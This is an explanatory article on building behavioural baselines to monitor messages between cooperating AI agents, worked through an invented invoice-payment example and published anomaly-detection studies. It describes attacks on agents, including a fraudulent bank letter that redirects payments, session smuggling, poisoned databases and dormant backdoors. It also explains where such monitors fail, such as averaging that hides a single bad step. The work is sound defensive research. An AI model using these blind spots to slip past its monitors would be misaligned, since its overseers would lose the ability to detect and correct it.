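# Behavioural Baselines for Communication Between AI Agents

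## What a baseline of agent communication is and what it is for

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, keep a record of its progress and send messages to other agents in pursuit of a task. Organisations now run these agents in groups, where one agent splits up a job and delegates the parts. The agents then exchange requests, answers and instructions over many turns, often without a person reading them. A behavioural baseline describes what these exchanges normally look like. Monitoring software compares each new exchange with the baseline and flags for review any that depart from it.

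Intrusion-detection systems have long monitored machines and networks for activity that does not fit the expected pattern. Communication between agents is harder to monitor this way because much of it is free text, and a harmful instruction can have the same length, timing and format as a harmless one.

A baseline also serves a different purpose from an ordinary activity log. In its customer guidance *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) explains that tracing shows what happened on one request, while monitoring against a baseline shows when many requests start to behave differently. AWS suggests measuring message rates between agents, how often each workflow runs, response times, the error rate for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents talk to which. It warns that switching on anomaly detection before establishing a baseline will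 produce either too many false alarms or too many misses. The guidance gives no test results to support this advice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the deployment frameworks of the time did not maintain behavioural baselines across sessions, so an operator who wanted one had to build it.

### Three agents and an invoice

A company might use three agents to pay its suppliers. An orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, opens each incoming invoice and asks a retrieval agent for the matching purchase order and the supplier's bank details. The retrieval agent searches the company's records and answers. If the amounts on the invoice and purchase order match, the orchestrator asks a payments agent to pay the supplier, which makes the transfer and reports back. When a supplier's bank details change, company policy requires a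 member of staff to confirm the new account before any money moves.

A simple invoice takes four messages: a request, an answer, a request for an action with outside effects (the payment) and a confirmation. These labels, which describe what each message does, are called message types. Some legitimate invoices need more messages. For example, if two purchase orders could match, the retrieval agent also sends a clarification question and waits for the reply, which brings the total to six.

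The whole exchange, from the orchestrator's first request to the last confirmation, is one session. A trace is the recorded sequence of a session's messages, tool calls and timings.

### What the record holds

Agents from different makers need a common format for their messages. One such format is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, counts more than 150 organisations that support it and says version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026. The protocol standardises tasks, messages, artifacts (whatever a task produces), and cards that describe an agent and how to reach it. A task moves through fixed states. It starts as submitted or working, may pause for more input or for authorisation, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

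In Google Cloud's reference documentation, a message has fields for its own identifier, the identifiers of its context and task, the sender's role, the content, metadata and extensions. It has no field for the time or the receiver's name, so a monitor has to get those from somewhere else.

A context identifier groups the tasks and messages that belong to one conversation. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, one context can contain many tasks and standalone messages, and because a finished task cannot restart, every follow-up request becomes a new task in the same context. In Google Cloud's description, the server (the agent that receives the request) creates the context identifier. The invoice company's retrieval and payments agents are separate servers, so one invoice may well produce two identifiers, which the operator has to join to see a single session.

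A2A also treats the agent at the other end as opaque. Ghumare explains that the caller gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. If an outside vendor runs the payments agent, the company's trace will show that the orchestrator requested a payment and that the task reached "completed", but not the tool calls in between.

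Standard tracing fills some of these gaps. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does as a set of timed operations, or spans. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for invoking an agent and executing a tool. Their fields cover the agent's name and identifier, the conversation, the model, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Message text is recorded only if a company opts in. With the defaults, the company will know which agent ran, when, and how much it read and wrote, but not what the agents told each other, which some kinds of baseline need. The conventions still had the status "Development" in April 2026, so field names may change.

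*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that logging tools widely capture each agent's local model calls and tool calls, but capture exchanges between agents less consistently. Recording both ends of an exchange is not enough, because the log must also preserve which agent was dealing with which. Logs also record permissions inconsistently. In the invoice case, the log might record a payment in full detail but not who authorised it.

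### Why a session may need judging as a whole

Suppose an invoice arrives from a familiar supplier for a familiar amount. The retrieval agent returns the purchase order and mentions that the supplier has changed banks. The orchestrator asks for the new account number. The retrieval agent supplies one from a letter attached to the invoice. The orchestrator requests payment to that account, and the payments agent pays.

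Every message in that session would pass inspection on its own. Suppliers do change banks, asking for the new account number is sensible, and the payment request is well formed and for the right amount. Together the messages are a problem because the new account number came from the same envelope as the demand for money, and the staff confirmation that should come between the two never happened. A filter that checks one message at a time can't detect that the confirmation is missing.

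*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) makes the general case with a similar chain of events, in which an agent reads untrusted content, its communication with other agents changes, no approval appears, and a privileged tool call follows. Each event is plausible on its own, and the deviation is visible only when they are considered together. The paper is conceptual and tests nothing, but in 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated "agent session smuggling", in which a malicious agent abuses a session it already has open with another agent. The team had not seen the attack in the wild and reported no flaw in A2A itself.

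Something similar can happen across many sessions at once. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of technical-support agents whose rate of passing cases to senior staff rises by one percentage point. That is 1.3 standard deviations above their usual rate, under the alarm level of 2.0, so the group's monitor reports normal operation. If every group has its own separate monitor, they can all report normal operation while the fleet as a whole undergoes a shift that none of them can detect.

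### From trusted traces to an alarm

Methods for building a baseline differ a great deal in their machinery, but they follow much the same steps.

1. Collect trusted traces, which are traces the operator believes to be normal. For the invoice company these might be a few months of payments that staff have already checked.
2. Describe them in a form that software can compare. The description can be as plain as the number of messages per session or the usual order of message types, or it can be a neural network's summary of the text.
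3. Give each new session an anomaly score, a number for how far it lies from the baseline.
4. Compare the score with a threshold and raise an alarm if the score is higher.
5. Review the alarm and decide what to do about it.

If someone has already written down the expected workflow, that document replaces much of the first two steps, and trusted traces are needed mainly to check that the document matches what the agents do.

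Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, built a monitor that examines the whole sequence. It logs a fixed set of events: the start and end of the application, the start and end of each agent's work, calls to an agent's language model, and tool use. The team simulated over 2,000 normal runs of each application they studied, including a trip planner and a real-estate assistant, and trained neural networks to reproduce the features of those runs. The anomaly score is the reproduction error, which is high for runs unlike the training data.

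They chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 score on a validation set of 200 runs, half of which contained failures. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of bad runs caught. The networks learned from normal runs alone, but setting the threshold depended on having a hundred runs with known failures, so a company with only good invoices on file could not set it that way.

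### Measuring a detector

The false-positive rate is the share of normal sessions that raise an alarm:

false-positive rate = false alarms ÷ all normal sessions

Precision is the share of alarms that are true:

precision = true alarms ÷ all alarms

The two are easy to confuse and can differ widely. Solomon and colleagues tested their combined detector on sets of 100 normal and 100 bad runs. Across seven failure scenarios, it raised an alarm on an average of about 27 normal runs and 77 bad ones, with an average precision of 0.75. The false-positive rate varied widely between scenarios. It was 6 per cent where malicious web pages sent the agents into loops, and 65 per cent where someone had poisoned the database they relied on. Precision also depends on the proportion of bad runs. If the test had included fewer of them, the same detector would still have raised about 27 false alarms but fewer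 true ones, so its precision would have been lower.

Both measures need a threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That makes it useful for comparing detectors, but an operator cannot work out from it how many alarms to expect.

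How well a detector performs depends heavily on what it learned from. A supervised detector trains on examples labelled normal or bad. A one-class detector trains only on normal examples, so it is the natural fit for a baseline built from trusted traces. An unsupervised detector gets no labels and has to find the odd cases in a mix of normal and bad examples, or judge them from general knowledge. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on 17,180 actions by agents working through escape-room puzzles, where about one action in five was wrong.

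| Kind of supervision | What the detector has to go on | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | No labels | 0.60 |
| One-class | Normal examples only | 0.70 |
| Semi-supervised | Labels for 5 per cent of the bad examples | 0.80 |
| Supervised | Labels for normal and bad examples | 0.88 |

The increases from 0.60 to 0.88 are large, but the best results require labelling agents' steps by hand, which is expensive. The figures cover honest errors in single actions, not whole sessions or attacks, so they do not carry over directly to the invoice company. They suggest, however, that a detector trained only on good behaviour starts at a significant disadvantage.

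### Unusual, mistaken and malicious

An anomaly score measures how unusual a session is, but the operator usually wants to know whether anything went wrong and whether somebody intended it.

Suppose the baseline flags the invoice with the new bank account. The supplier may have moved banks, in which case the session is unusual but harmless. The retrieval agent may have opened the wrong supplier's file by mistake. Or a fraudster may have written the letter. The trace could look nearly the same in all three cases, but the company would let the payment through in the first, correct a record in the second and freeze the account in the third. This is why Brömme insists that anomalous behaviour is not proof of malicious intent, and separates the strength of the evidence from the damage a deviation could do.

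Mistakes are hard to tell from attacks even after a run has been flagged. Solomon and colleagues gave flagged runs to a second agent that sorted them by cause. It cut the false-positive rate by about 60 per cent on average, but it tended to label attacks as hallucinations, the confident errors that language models make without being attacked. The team's explanation is that an attack often makes an agent's output diverge from its input in the same way a hallucination does.

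A bad session can also look ordinary. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, unsupervised and one-class detectors often had more trouble with errors that ruined a puzzle than with harmless errors. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that a dormant backdoor, a hidden instruction in a model's weights that waits for a trigger, produces no deviation from a baseline until the trigger arrives.

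### Where "normal" comes from

Every score depends on a prior decision about what counts as normal, and there are three main ways to make that decision. The first uses past traffic, so a session is suspect to the degree that it differs from trusted traces of the agents' behaviour. The second uses a declared workflow, in which people specify in advance which agent may ask which other agent for what, and a session is suspect if it breaks those rules. The third uses each session's own task, so a message is suspect if it does nothing for the request that opened the session, however common or permitted such messages are.

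The three views differ on questions of fact. If two honest runs of the same invoice can differ widely, past traffic is a loose standard, but a short list of rules may still work. If harmful sessions mostly look ordinary, a detector of unusual sessions will miss most of them, however well it learns. Bad sessions may also be so rare that most alarms are false under any of the three views, in which case the usable one depends on how much work it takes to review the alarms. Companies also change their processes. When this one adds a fourth agent to check tax codes, a person or system has to update the baseline without making the fraudster's letter count as normal.

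## Learning normal from past traffic: counts, timing and message order

The simplest way to define normal is to count what the agents have done before. If the invoice company's orchestrator has sent the payments agent one request per invoice for six months, an invoice that produces five requests is unusual, and software can detect that without reading the messages. Statistical baselines extend this from counts to the delays between messages and their order.

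The best argument for these baselines is that they need no list of attacks. A filter built from known attacks may miss a new one, but a burst of payment requests raises the count whatever caused it. The baselines also take little compute. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, sorted each of a working agent's tool calls into one of a few kinds of step, in less than a millisecond per call and with no extra call to a language model. The alarms are easy to explain too, because a reviewer who reads "12 payment requests, where sessions like this usually have 4" can check both numbers in the log.

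Most of these measurements need only the agents' names and the times of their messages. The method can therefore work where the company does not store message text, or where an outside vendor runs one of the agents.

### From user profiles to system calls

Computer security has used statistical baselines for decades. Systems such as Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model kept a statistical profile of each user, adjusted it gradually as the user's habits changed, and treated an abrupt change as a possible intrusion.

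Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. Running programs constantly make system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. The team traced normal runs of a program and recorded which calls followed which within a short window. They slid the same window along a new trace and counted the pairs of calls that were missing from their records. In the paper's small demonstration, which looks three calls ahead, changing one call in a trace of eight produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22 per cent.

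Most of the testing used sendmail, a mail-delivery program. The team sent 112 artificial messages through it, varying their length, content and routing. These generated over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, and almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The team then ran real attacks. With a window of six calls, the successful ones produced mismatch rates of 0.3 to 4.2 per cent, although the database contained no information about any of them.

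The experiment does not show how many false alarms the method would raise on a busy mail server. The team built the database from artificial mail and added mismatches to it as they found them, which is partly why normal mail scored zero.

The result may not carry over to agents. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because a program's code does not change and its system calls are at fixed places in that code. A language model writes each message afresh and may not handle the same invoice the same way twice. Forrest and colleagues also expected the method to miss an intruder who logs in with somebody else's password, since the programs would behave normally. The fraudster's letter in the invoice example poses a similar problem, because it gets the agents to do ordinary things for the wrong person.

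### What to count

For agents, the main measurements are these:

| Feature | How the invoice company could measure it | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent pair | Messages from the orchestrator to the retrieval agent in each session | A loop, or one agent probing another |
| Request types | Share of requests that ask for bank details | An agent collecting data it does not need |
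| Actions per session | Payments requested | Duplicate or unauthorised payments |
| Turns | Messages from the first request to the close | A confused or stuck task |
| Delays | Time between a request and its answer | A slow service, or unexpected extra work |
| New pairs | First message ever from the retrieval agent to the payments agent | A new workflow, or an agent bypassing the orchestrator |

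AWS advises operators to baseline five coordination metrics, three of which have counterparts in the table. The other two, workflow frequency and the error rate for each pair of agents, only make sense across many sessions. AWS advises collecting all five during normal operation, then using its monitoring service, CloudWatch, to flag statistical deviations. It also recommends scheduled searches of the logs for loops, instructions from unexpected sources and attempts to reach resources outside an agent's scope.

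*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes other signs that appear only across a sequence of messages, including repeated probing for personal information and agents that join and leave in unusual patterns.

Reply delays are hard to measure because the monitor has to know which message each reply answers. *Time to Talk* (2025) studied a language-model agent that played the party game Mafia with people in a group chat. Matching replies to messages was difficult, so the study measured the time since anybody's last message and the time between consecutive messages from the same player. The agent sent about as many messages as a human player, with less variation in timing and quantity. Low variation makes a baseline more useful, but the study covered only one agent in one game.

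In A2A, the agent protocol described earlier, a task identifier links each answer to its request, so the invoice company can measure the delay directly. A few very slow replies can inflate the average and the spread, but scoring the logarithm of the delay reduces that effect.

### Scoring a count

A z-score measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean:

z = (observed count − mean count) ÷ standard deviation

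Take an invented example. The company settles each supplier's monthly statement in a single session, and one statement can cover several invoices. In the trusted traces, the orchestrator sends the payments agent an average of 4 requests per session, with a variance of 6. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 2.45. A new session contains 12 requests, so:

z = (12 − 4) ÷ 2.45 = 3.27

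A common shortcut is to assume that counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant rate. Its variance equals its mean, so the operator needs only the average. Here the standard deviation would be 2 and z would be 4.0.

The shortcut exaggerates how unusual the session is, because payment requests don't arrive independently. Some suppliers send long statements and others send short ones, which spreads the counts out. If the company set its threshold at 3, an honest session with 11 requests would raise an alarm under the Poisson assumption (z = 3.5) but not with the measured variance (z = 2.86).

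Converting even a correctly calculated z-score into a probability requires assuming a distribution. Under a normal distribution, about one session in 1,800 would have 12 or more requests. But counts cannot fall below zero, and they often have a long upper tail. Under a negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the mean, the same mean and variance give about one session in 135. With enough trusted traces, the company can count how many past sessions had 12 or more requests instead of assuming a distribution. It would need to do this for every feature it monitors, and each extra feature adds another chance of a false alarm.

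### Giving each message a type

A monitor can count payment requests only if it can tell them apart from other messages. Older languages for communication between software agents made this easy. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that two of them, KQML and FIPA-ACL, defined labels such as inform, request, agree and propose.

A2A has no equivalent label, but its task states provide some of the same information. Of the states listed in Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, "submitted" corresponds to a request, "input required" to a clarification question, and "completed" to an answer or a confirmation. The states do not distinguish a request for a purchase order from a request for a payment, but a monitor can usually distinguish them by which agent receives the request or which tool that agent then calls.

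Developers could also include the type in the message itself, since A2A messages can contain structured data, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to the protocol. But an agent under an attacker's control could label a payment as a routine question. For actions with outside effects, an independent record of the tool call is better evidence than the sender's label.

Deng labelled steps as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, mostly by rule. For example, reading a file for the first time counted as exploring, while reading a file the agent had just written counted as verifying. The rules could not identify planning from tool calls, so the agent labelled its own planning steps.

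When the only evidence is free text, researchers often use a language model to classify it. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, split agents' messages into segments and had a model mark each one as a question, disagreement, suggestion or acknowledgement. A segment could have several labels, which works for counting, but analysing message order usually requires one label per step. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, avoided this problem by having their model choose the dominant label for each span of text.

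The usual measure of a labeller's quality is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Chun and Ahmed found a kappa of 0.88 between their model and human labellers, with 92 per cent accuracy. Their categories, such as answer, reasoning and verification, suit agents solving test problems, so a company would have to repeat the check on its own message types. For the original check, two people each spent over 40 hours on a sample of 400 traces before the model labelled all 41,330.

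Some message types are harder to label than others. Keluskar and colleagues compared their labels with those of a second model and found a kappa of 0.81 for acknowledgements but 0.67 for questions. For disagreements, the models agreed 94 per cent of the time, yet kappa was only 0.69. Most segments contained no disagreement, so the models would often have agreed by chance, which kappa corrects for. This matters for a baseline because the message types that worry an operator are often rare, and an overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance on them.

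People also find this labelling difficult. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared labels from a panel of three models with a researcher's labels on 60 messages that people had sent to an AI assistant. Agreement (kappa) was 0.93 for direct requests for a solution but 0.56 for questions that showed a gap in knowledge. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025), four people who labelled the same conversations between players often disagreed, and they agreed with automated labels even less than with one another.

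### Scoring the order of messages

Message counts don't record order, so a session in which staff confirm a bank account before the payment has the same counts as one in which they confirm it afterwards.

A Markov chain captures some of this information in a table of probabilities for which message type comes next, given the current one. Forrest and colleagues suggested it as an extension of their method, which recorded whether a sequence had ever occurred but not how often. The company builds the table by counting how often each type follows each other type in its trusted traces.

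Surprisal turns these probabilities into a score:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A step that happens half the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, one that happens a quarter of the time has 2 bits, and one that always happens has 0 bits.

In a second invented example, the same company uses its agents to answer suppliers who ask when they will be paid. The orchestrator sends a request to the retrieval agent, which answers or asks for clarification. Most sessions end with an answer, but occasionally an answer leads to an action with outside effects, such as releasing a payment the company had put on hold.

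| Step | Probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Request to clarification | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| Clarification to request | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Answer to end | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Answer to request | 0.28 | 1.84 |
| Answer to action | 0.02 | 5.64 |

The other 5 per cent of clarifications end the session.

A simple enquiry goes from request to answer to end. Its two steps have an average surprisal of (0.15 + 0.51) ÷ 2 = 0.33 bits.

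Now suppose a session runs request, clarification, request, clarification, request, answer, action. Its six steps average (3.32 + 0.07 + 3.32 + 0.07 + 0.15 + 5.64) ÷ 6 = 2.10 bits, more than six times as much. The alarm can also show that the two clarifications contributed 6.6 bits and the action 5.6, so a reviewer knows which messages to read first.

Deng's data give weak evidence that the order of an agent's steps is related to whether its task succeeds. One agent succeeded in 92.5 per cent of 347 tasks. The rate was 83.3 per cent for tasks where it planned, explored and then planned again, and 94.4 per cent for tasks with three exploring steps in a row. But only 42 tasks contained the plan-explore-plan pattern, and about seven of them failed. Four kinds of step allow 64 different three-step patterns, so one of them could easily look bad by chance.

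A baseline learned from agents that rarely check their work will flag checking as suspicious. In the same data, the agent checked its work after only 2.1 per cent of its executing steps, so a check would get a surprisal score of 5.6 bits, about as high as the unexpected action in the invented example. Yet all 20 tasks in which a check directly followed an executing step succeeded. Deng found that checks were similarly rare in 2,000 public runs of a different agent.

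A basic Markov chain also predicts each message from only the one before it. In the fraudulent invoice session, the orchestrator asks for a new account number, gets an answer and requests payment. An answer followed by a payment request is normal for an invoice, so the chain gives that step a low surprisal, even though this payment, unlike most, needed confirmation from staff first.

Basing each probability on the last two messages would help in some cases, but it needs more data. With four message types and an end marker, the basic chain has 20 probabilities to estimate, and the longer memory raises that to 80. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a method that fits both versions and keeps the simpler one unless the longer memory improves the fit enough to justify the extra probabilities. On seven controlled sets of traces, the fitted chains predicted, to within about 5 percentage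 points, the share of runs that would succeed within a given number of steps. The method has not yet had the same test on raw traces from the standard agent benchmarks. It also tests how well a chain describes normal runs, not whether the chain can detect bad ones.

### What a wrong label does to the score

Every message in the middle of a session belongs to two steps, one from the previous message and one to the next, so a wrong label on that message corrupts both steps.

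If the labeller mislabels the answer in a simple supplier enquiry as a clarification question, the session appears to run request, clarification, end. Its average surprisal rises from 0.33 to 3.82 bits, well above the suspicious session's 2.10. If a labeller is right 92 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will label every message correctly in only about 61 per cent of six-message sessions.

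Mistakes in the trusted traces can have the opposite effect. If the labeller marks 5 per cent of ordinary follow-up requests as actions, the estimated probability of an action after an answer rises from 0.020 to 0.034 and its surprisal falls from 5.64 to 4.88 bits, so the step the company most wants to catch looks more normal than it is. For rare, high-stakes message types, it makes sense to check the labels in the trusted traces by hand.

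### Steps that have never happened before

If no request in the supplier-enquiry traces was followed directly by an action, that step has an estimated probability of zero and therefore infinite surprisal. A single occurrence would outweigh everything else in the session.

Smoothing prevents this by giving unseen steps a small probability. The most common version, Laplace smoothing, adds 1 to every count:

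smoothed probability = (times this step occurred + 1) ÷ (times the current type occurred + number of possible next types)

In the supplier enquiries, five types can come next after a message, counting the end of the session as a type. If the company has recorded 1,000 requests and none was followed directly by an action, the smoothed probability of that sequence is 1 ÷ 1,005 and the surprisal is about 10 bits. With only 20 recorded requests, the probability is 1 ÷ 25 and the surprisal is 4.6 bits.

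The score for an unseen step therefore depends on how much traffic the company has collected. With only 20 requests on record, a step that has never happened scores lower than the action after an answer, which happens one time in 50. This is partly reasonable, because 20 requests are too few to show that a step never happens. But a threshold set on a small baseline will not suit a large one.

Another option is to leave out parts of the chain that have too little data. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) builds chains from agents' tool calls in ten separate worlds and includes an action only if agents performed it at least 20 times. It also re-estimates the chain in each world to see how much the probabilities vary. The invoice company could re-estimate its own chain for each month of traffic.

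### Long sessions and single odd steps

Surprisal accumulates with every step, so a monitor that added it up would penalise long sessions. An honest supplier who asks ten questions in one session and gets an answer to each would total 18.6 bits over 20 steps, while the suspicious session totals 12.6 bits over six. Dividing by the number of steps ranks them correctly, with 0.93 bits per step for the honest session and 2.10 for the suspicious one. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) similarly averages smoothed surprisal, but for activity passing between the layers of a model rather than for messages.

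Averaging can hide one odd step among many ordinary ones. If the ten-question session ends with the release of a held payment, its average rises only to 1.18 bits. An honest enquiry with two clarifications, one answer and no action averages 1.24 bits, so the session with the unusual payment looks more normal than the honest one.

Forrest and colleagues had the same difficulty with real attacks. One attack on sendmail produced 24 mismatches, but the trace was so long that they made up only 0.3 per cent of the total. An attack on a printing program produced half as many mismatches but a rate of 1.4 per cent. A mail-forwarding loop, which can slow a machine down but is not an attack, had a rate of 1.8 per cent, higher than either attack.

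The usual remedy is to report the highest surprisal of any single step alongside the average, or to average over a short moving window. The highest surprisal is 5.64 bits in the ten-question session and 3.32 bits in the honest enquiry with two clarifications. Using this maximum brings back some of the bias against long sessions, since every extra step is another chance for something rare to happen, so a company that uses it may need a higher threshold for longer sessions.

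### Which sessions to compare

The twelve payment requests in the first example were only mildly unusual for a monthly statement, but they would be extremely unusual for a single invoice. A baseline that mixed both kinds of session would have a wide spread and might miss twelve requests for one invoice.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* advises choosing measurements separately for each agent, because generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections. It suggests tracking outgoing email and searches across several customers' records for a customer-support agent, and the rate of code submissions and the commands run for a coding agent. It also recommends limits that adjust to normal variation rather than fixed ones, saying they cause fewer false alarms, but it gives no figures.

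A baseline for each agent can miss a change in whom the agent talks to. For example, the retrieval agent might start sending some of its messages straight to the payments agent while its total stays normal. A baseline for each pair of agents would show the change at once. Message order is easiest to judge within a workflow, because the same two agents may exchange messages in one order for invoices and another for refunds.

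Measurements by Chun and Ahmed support keeping a separate baseline for each workflow. They gave the same maths problems to groups of agents organised in different ways. When the agents debated, between 37 and 44 per cent of their responses contained some verification, depending on the underlying model. When agents without assigned roles answered in turn, under 0.5 per cent did. If a company pooled traffic from both arrangements, the average rate would be too low for the debating agents and too high for the others.

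Keeping a separate baseline for each pair of agents in each workflow leaves less data for each baseline. Ten agents can form 90 ordered pairs, and if every pair could take part in five workflows, there would be 450 baselines, most with few sessions or none. A practical compromise is to use the workflow's baseline for a pair until that pair has enough traffic of its own.

### Agents without a history

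When the invoice company adds a fourth agent, which checks tax codes, the monitor has no past traffic for that agent to learn from. The new agent forms a new pair with each agent it exchanges messages with, so a monitor that flags new pairs will raise an alarm for each one.

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, recorded a program's normal behaviour both by running it through as many of its normal uses as possible and by tracing it while people used it for real work. The invoice company could follow the first approach by feeding the agents test invoices with valid tax codes, missing codes, foreign suppliers and corrected totals. This gives it a baseline before launch, but only for situations the testers thought of. Tracing live work captures the situations they missed, but an attack during the first weeks could become part of the baseline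 unless staff check those sessions.

Common steps soon appear in either kind of data, but rare ones may take a long time. If an answer legitimately leads to a particular action one time in 50, there is a 67 per cent chance that the action will not follow any of the first 20 answers, and a 13 per cent chance that it will not follow any of the first 100. Twenty observations may be enough to show an agent's usual routine, but not which unusual actions are legitimate. Until the new agent has more history, staff will have to review its first actions of each kind or decide in advance which ones to allow.

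## Learning normal from past traffic: neural models and communication graphs

Counts, delays and message types don't capture the content of messages. In the invoice example, the retrieval agent might answer a request for bank details with an account number from the company's records, or with one from the fraudster's letter. Both answers would be about the same length and come from the same agent at the same point in the session, so a baseline built on counts and message order would score them almost identically.

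Neural networks can learn from the text too, and from how many measurements vary together. The monitor usually first turns each message into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It can then measure how far the embeddings of a new message or session are from those of the trusted traces. Some detectors also treat the agents as a communication network and compare each agent with the others in it.

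### Reconstruction error

Many of these detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a short summary and then tries to rebuild the input from that summary. Training on normal traces teaches the network the regularities of normal traffic. Input that breaks those regularities comes back distorted, and the size of the distortion is the anomaly score:

reconstruction error = average of (actual value − rebuilt value)²

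In an invented example, a network must compress two measurements of each session, the number of messages and the number of tokens, into one number and then reconstruct both. Agents in the company's trusted traces use about 200 tokens per message, so the network can store the message count and calculate the tokens from it. It reconstructs a session with 4 messages and 840 tokens as 4.1 messages and 820 tokens. A session with 4 messages and 2,400 tokens doesn't follow that ratio, and the closest reconstruction the network can produce is 8 messages and 1,600 tokens. If tokens are counted in units of 200, the mean squared error is 0.01 for the ordinary session and 16 for the odd one.

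Separate z-scores for message count and token count could miss a four-message session that uses 2,400 tokens. Four messages is a common length, and a 12-message session can legitimately use that many tokens, so only the combination is unusual.

The method depends on the network having to compress each session. A network with enough capacity to store everything could copy any session, good or bad, and would never raise an alarm. Even a well-chosen network will accurately rebuild a bad session that follows the same patterns as the good ones, and so will miss it.

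### Execution features against text

The monitor that Solomon and colleagues built contains three autoencoders, which makes it possible to compare what text and other measurements each contribute. It works in four steps:

1. Each time an agent runs, the monitor records 35 execution features, such as the time taken, the gaps between steps, the tokens read and written, tool failures and repeated actions.
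2. It converts every output of the agents' language models into an embedding of 384 numbers.
3. One autoencoder learns to rebuild the sequence of execution features and another the sequence of embeddings. Both are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward as they go.
4. A third, simpler autoencoder takes the summaries from the other two and learns to rebuild the pair.

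Once trained, the combined detector took 0.06 seconds on average to reach a decision. The fastest alternative that used a language model to judge the run took more than 8 seconds.

The team tested seven failure scenarios and staged five of them as attacks. Three attacks targeted a trip planner through the user's request. One added false information, one forced badly formatted output so that the agents kept retrying, and one planted an instruction that took effect only for an agent with a particular name. Of the other two attacks, one used web pages that led agents in circles and the other used a poisoned database. The remaining two scenarios, hallucinations and biased answers, arose without an attack in two applications the team built around public question sets.

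The table shows the share of runs that each detector classified correctly when the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half the test runs were bad, so random guessing would score about 0.50.

| Failure | Execution features | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information in the request | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Forced retries | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Instruction triggered by an agent's name | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
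| Web pages that cause loops | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Poisoned database | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Hallucination | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Bias | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Text helps most when an attack changes what the agents believe but not their workload. Agents with a poisoned database still look things up and write reports, so their execution features reveal almost nothing. Loops waste time and tokens, so they show up in execution features without any text.

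Averaged over the seven rows, accuracy was 71 per cent with execution features, 77 per cent with text and 75 per cent with both. The combination did worse than text alone mostly because of the poisoned database. The team also tried joining the two kinds of data before the autoencoder instead of after it. That raised accuracy on the poisoned database from 48 to 72 per cent but lowered it on hallucinations from 77 to 68 per cent. Neither design is clearly better for a company that doesn't know which failure it will face.

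The advantage of text also depends on which model the agents use. With o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, execution features identified bias with an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.59 for text.

Solomon and colleagues also tested LogBERT, an older neural network that takes only the order of logged events as input and learns to fill in hidden ones. It resembles the message-order baselines in the previous section but can use a much longer stretch of history. Its accuracy was 0.96 on the looping web pages, better than any of the three autoencoders, and 0.51 on hallucination and bias, which is close to guessing. On the poisoned database it scored 0.73, slightly above the text autoencoder. The poisoning evidently changed the order of events as well as the wording, so a monitor without access to text could sometimes have detected it.

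### Why averaging hides a bad step

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) shows why the simple method of averaging each session's message embeddings works badly for comparing sessions of different lengths. Its experiments cover single agents' plans for a task, but the arithmetic is the same for a session between agents.

Averaging over a long plan dilutes the effect of one bad step, as it does with average surprisal. If the step lies a distance *d* from where a normal one would be, the average over *n* steps moves by only *d* ÷ *n*. The average also moves whenever the task changes, so the effect of one bad step is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Like counting, averaging discards the order of the steps.

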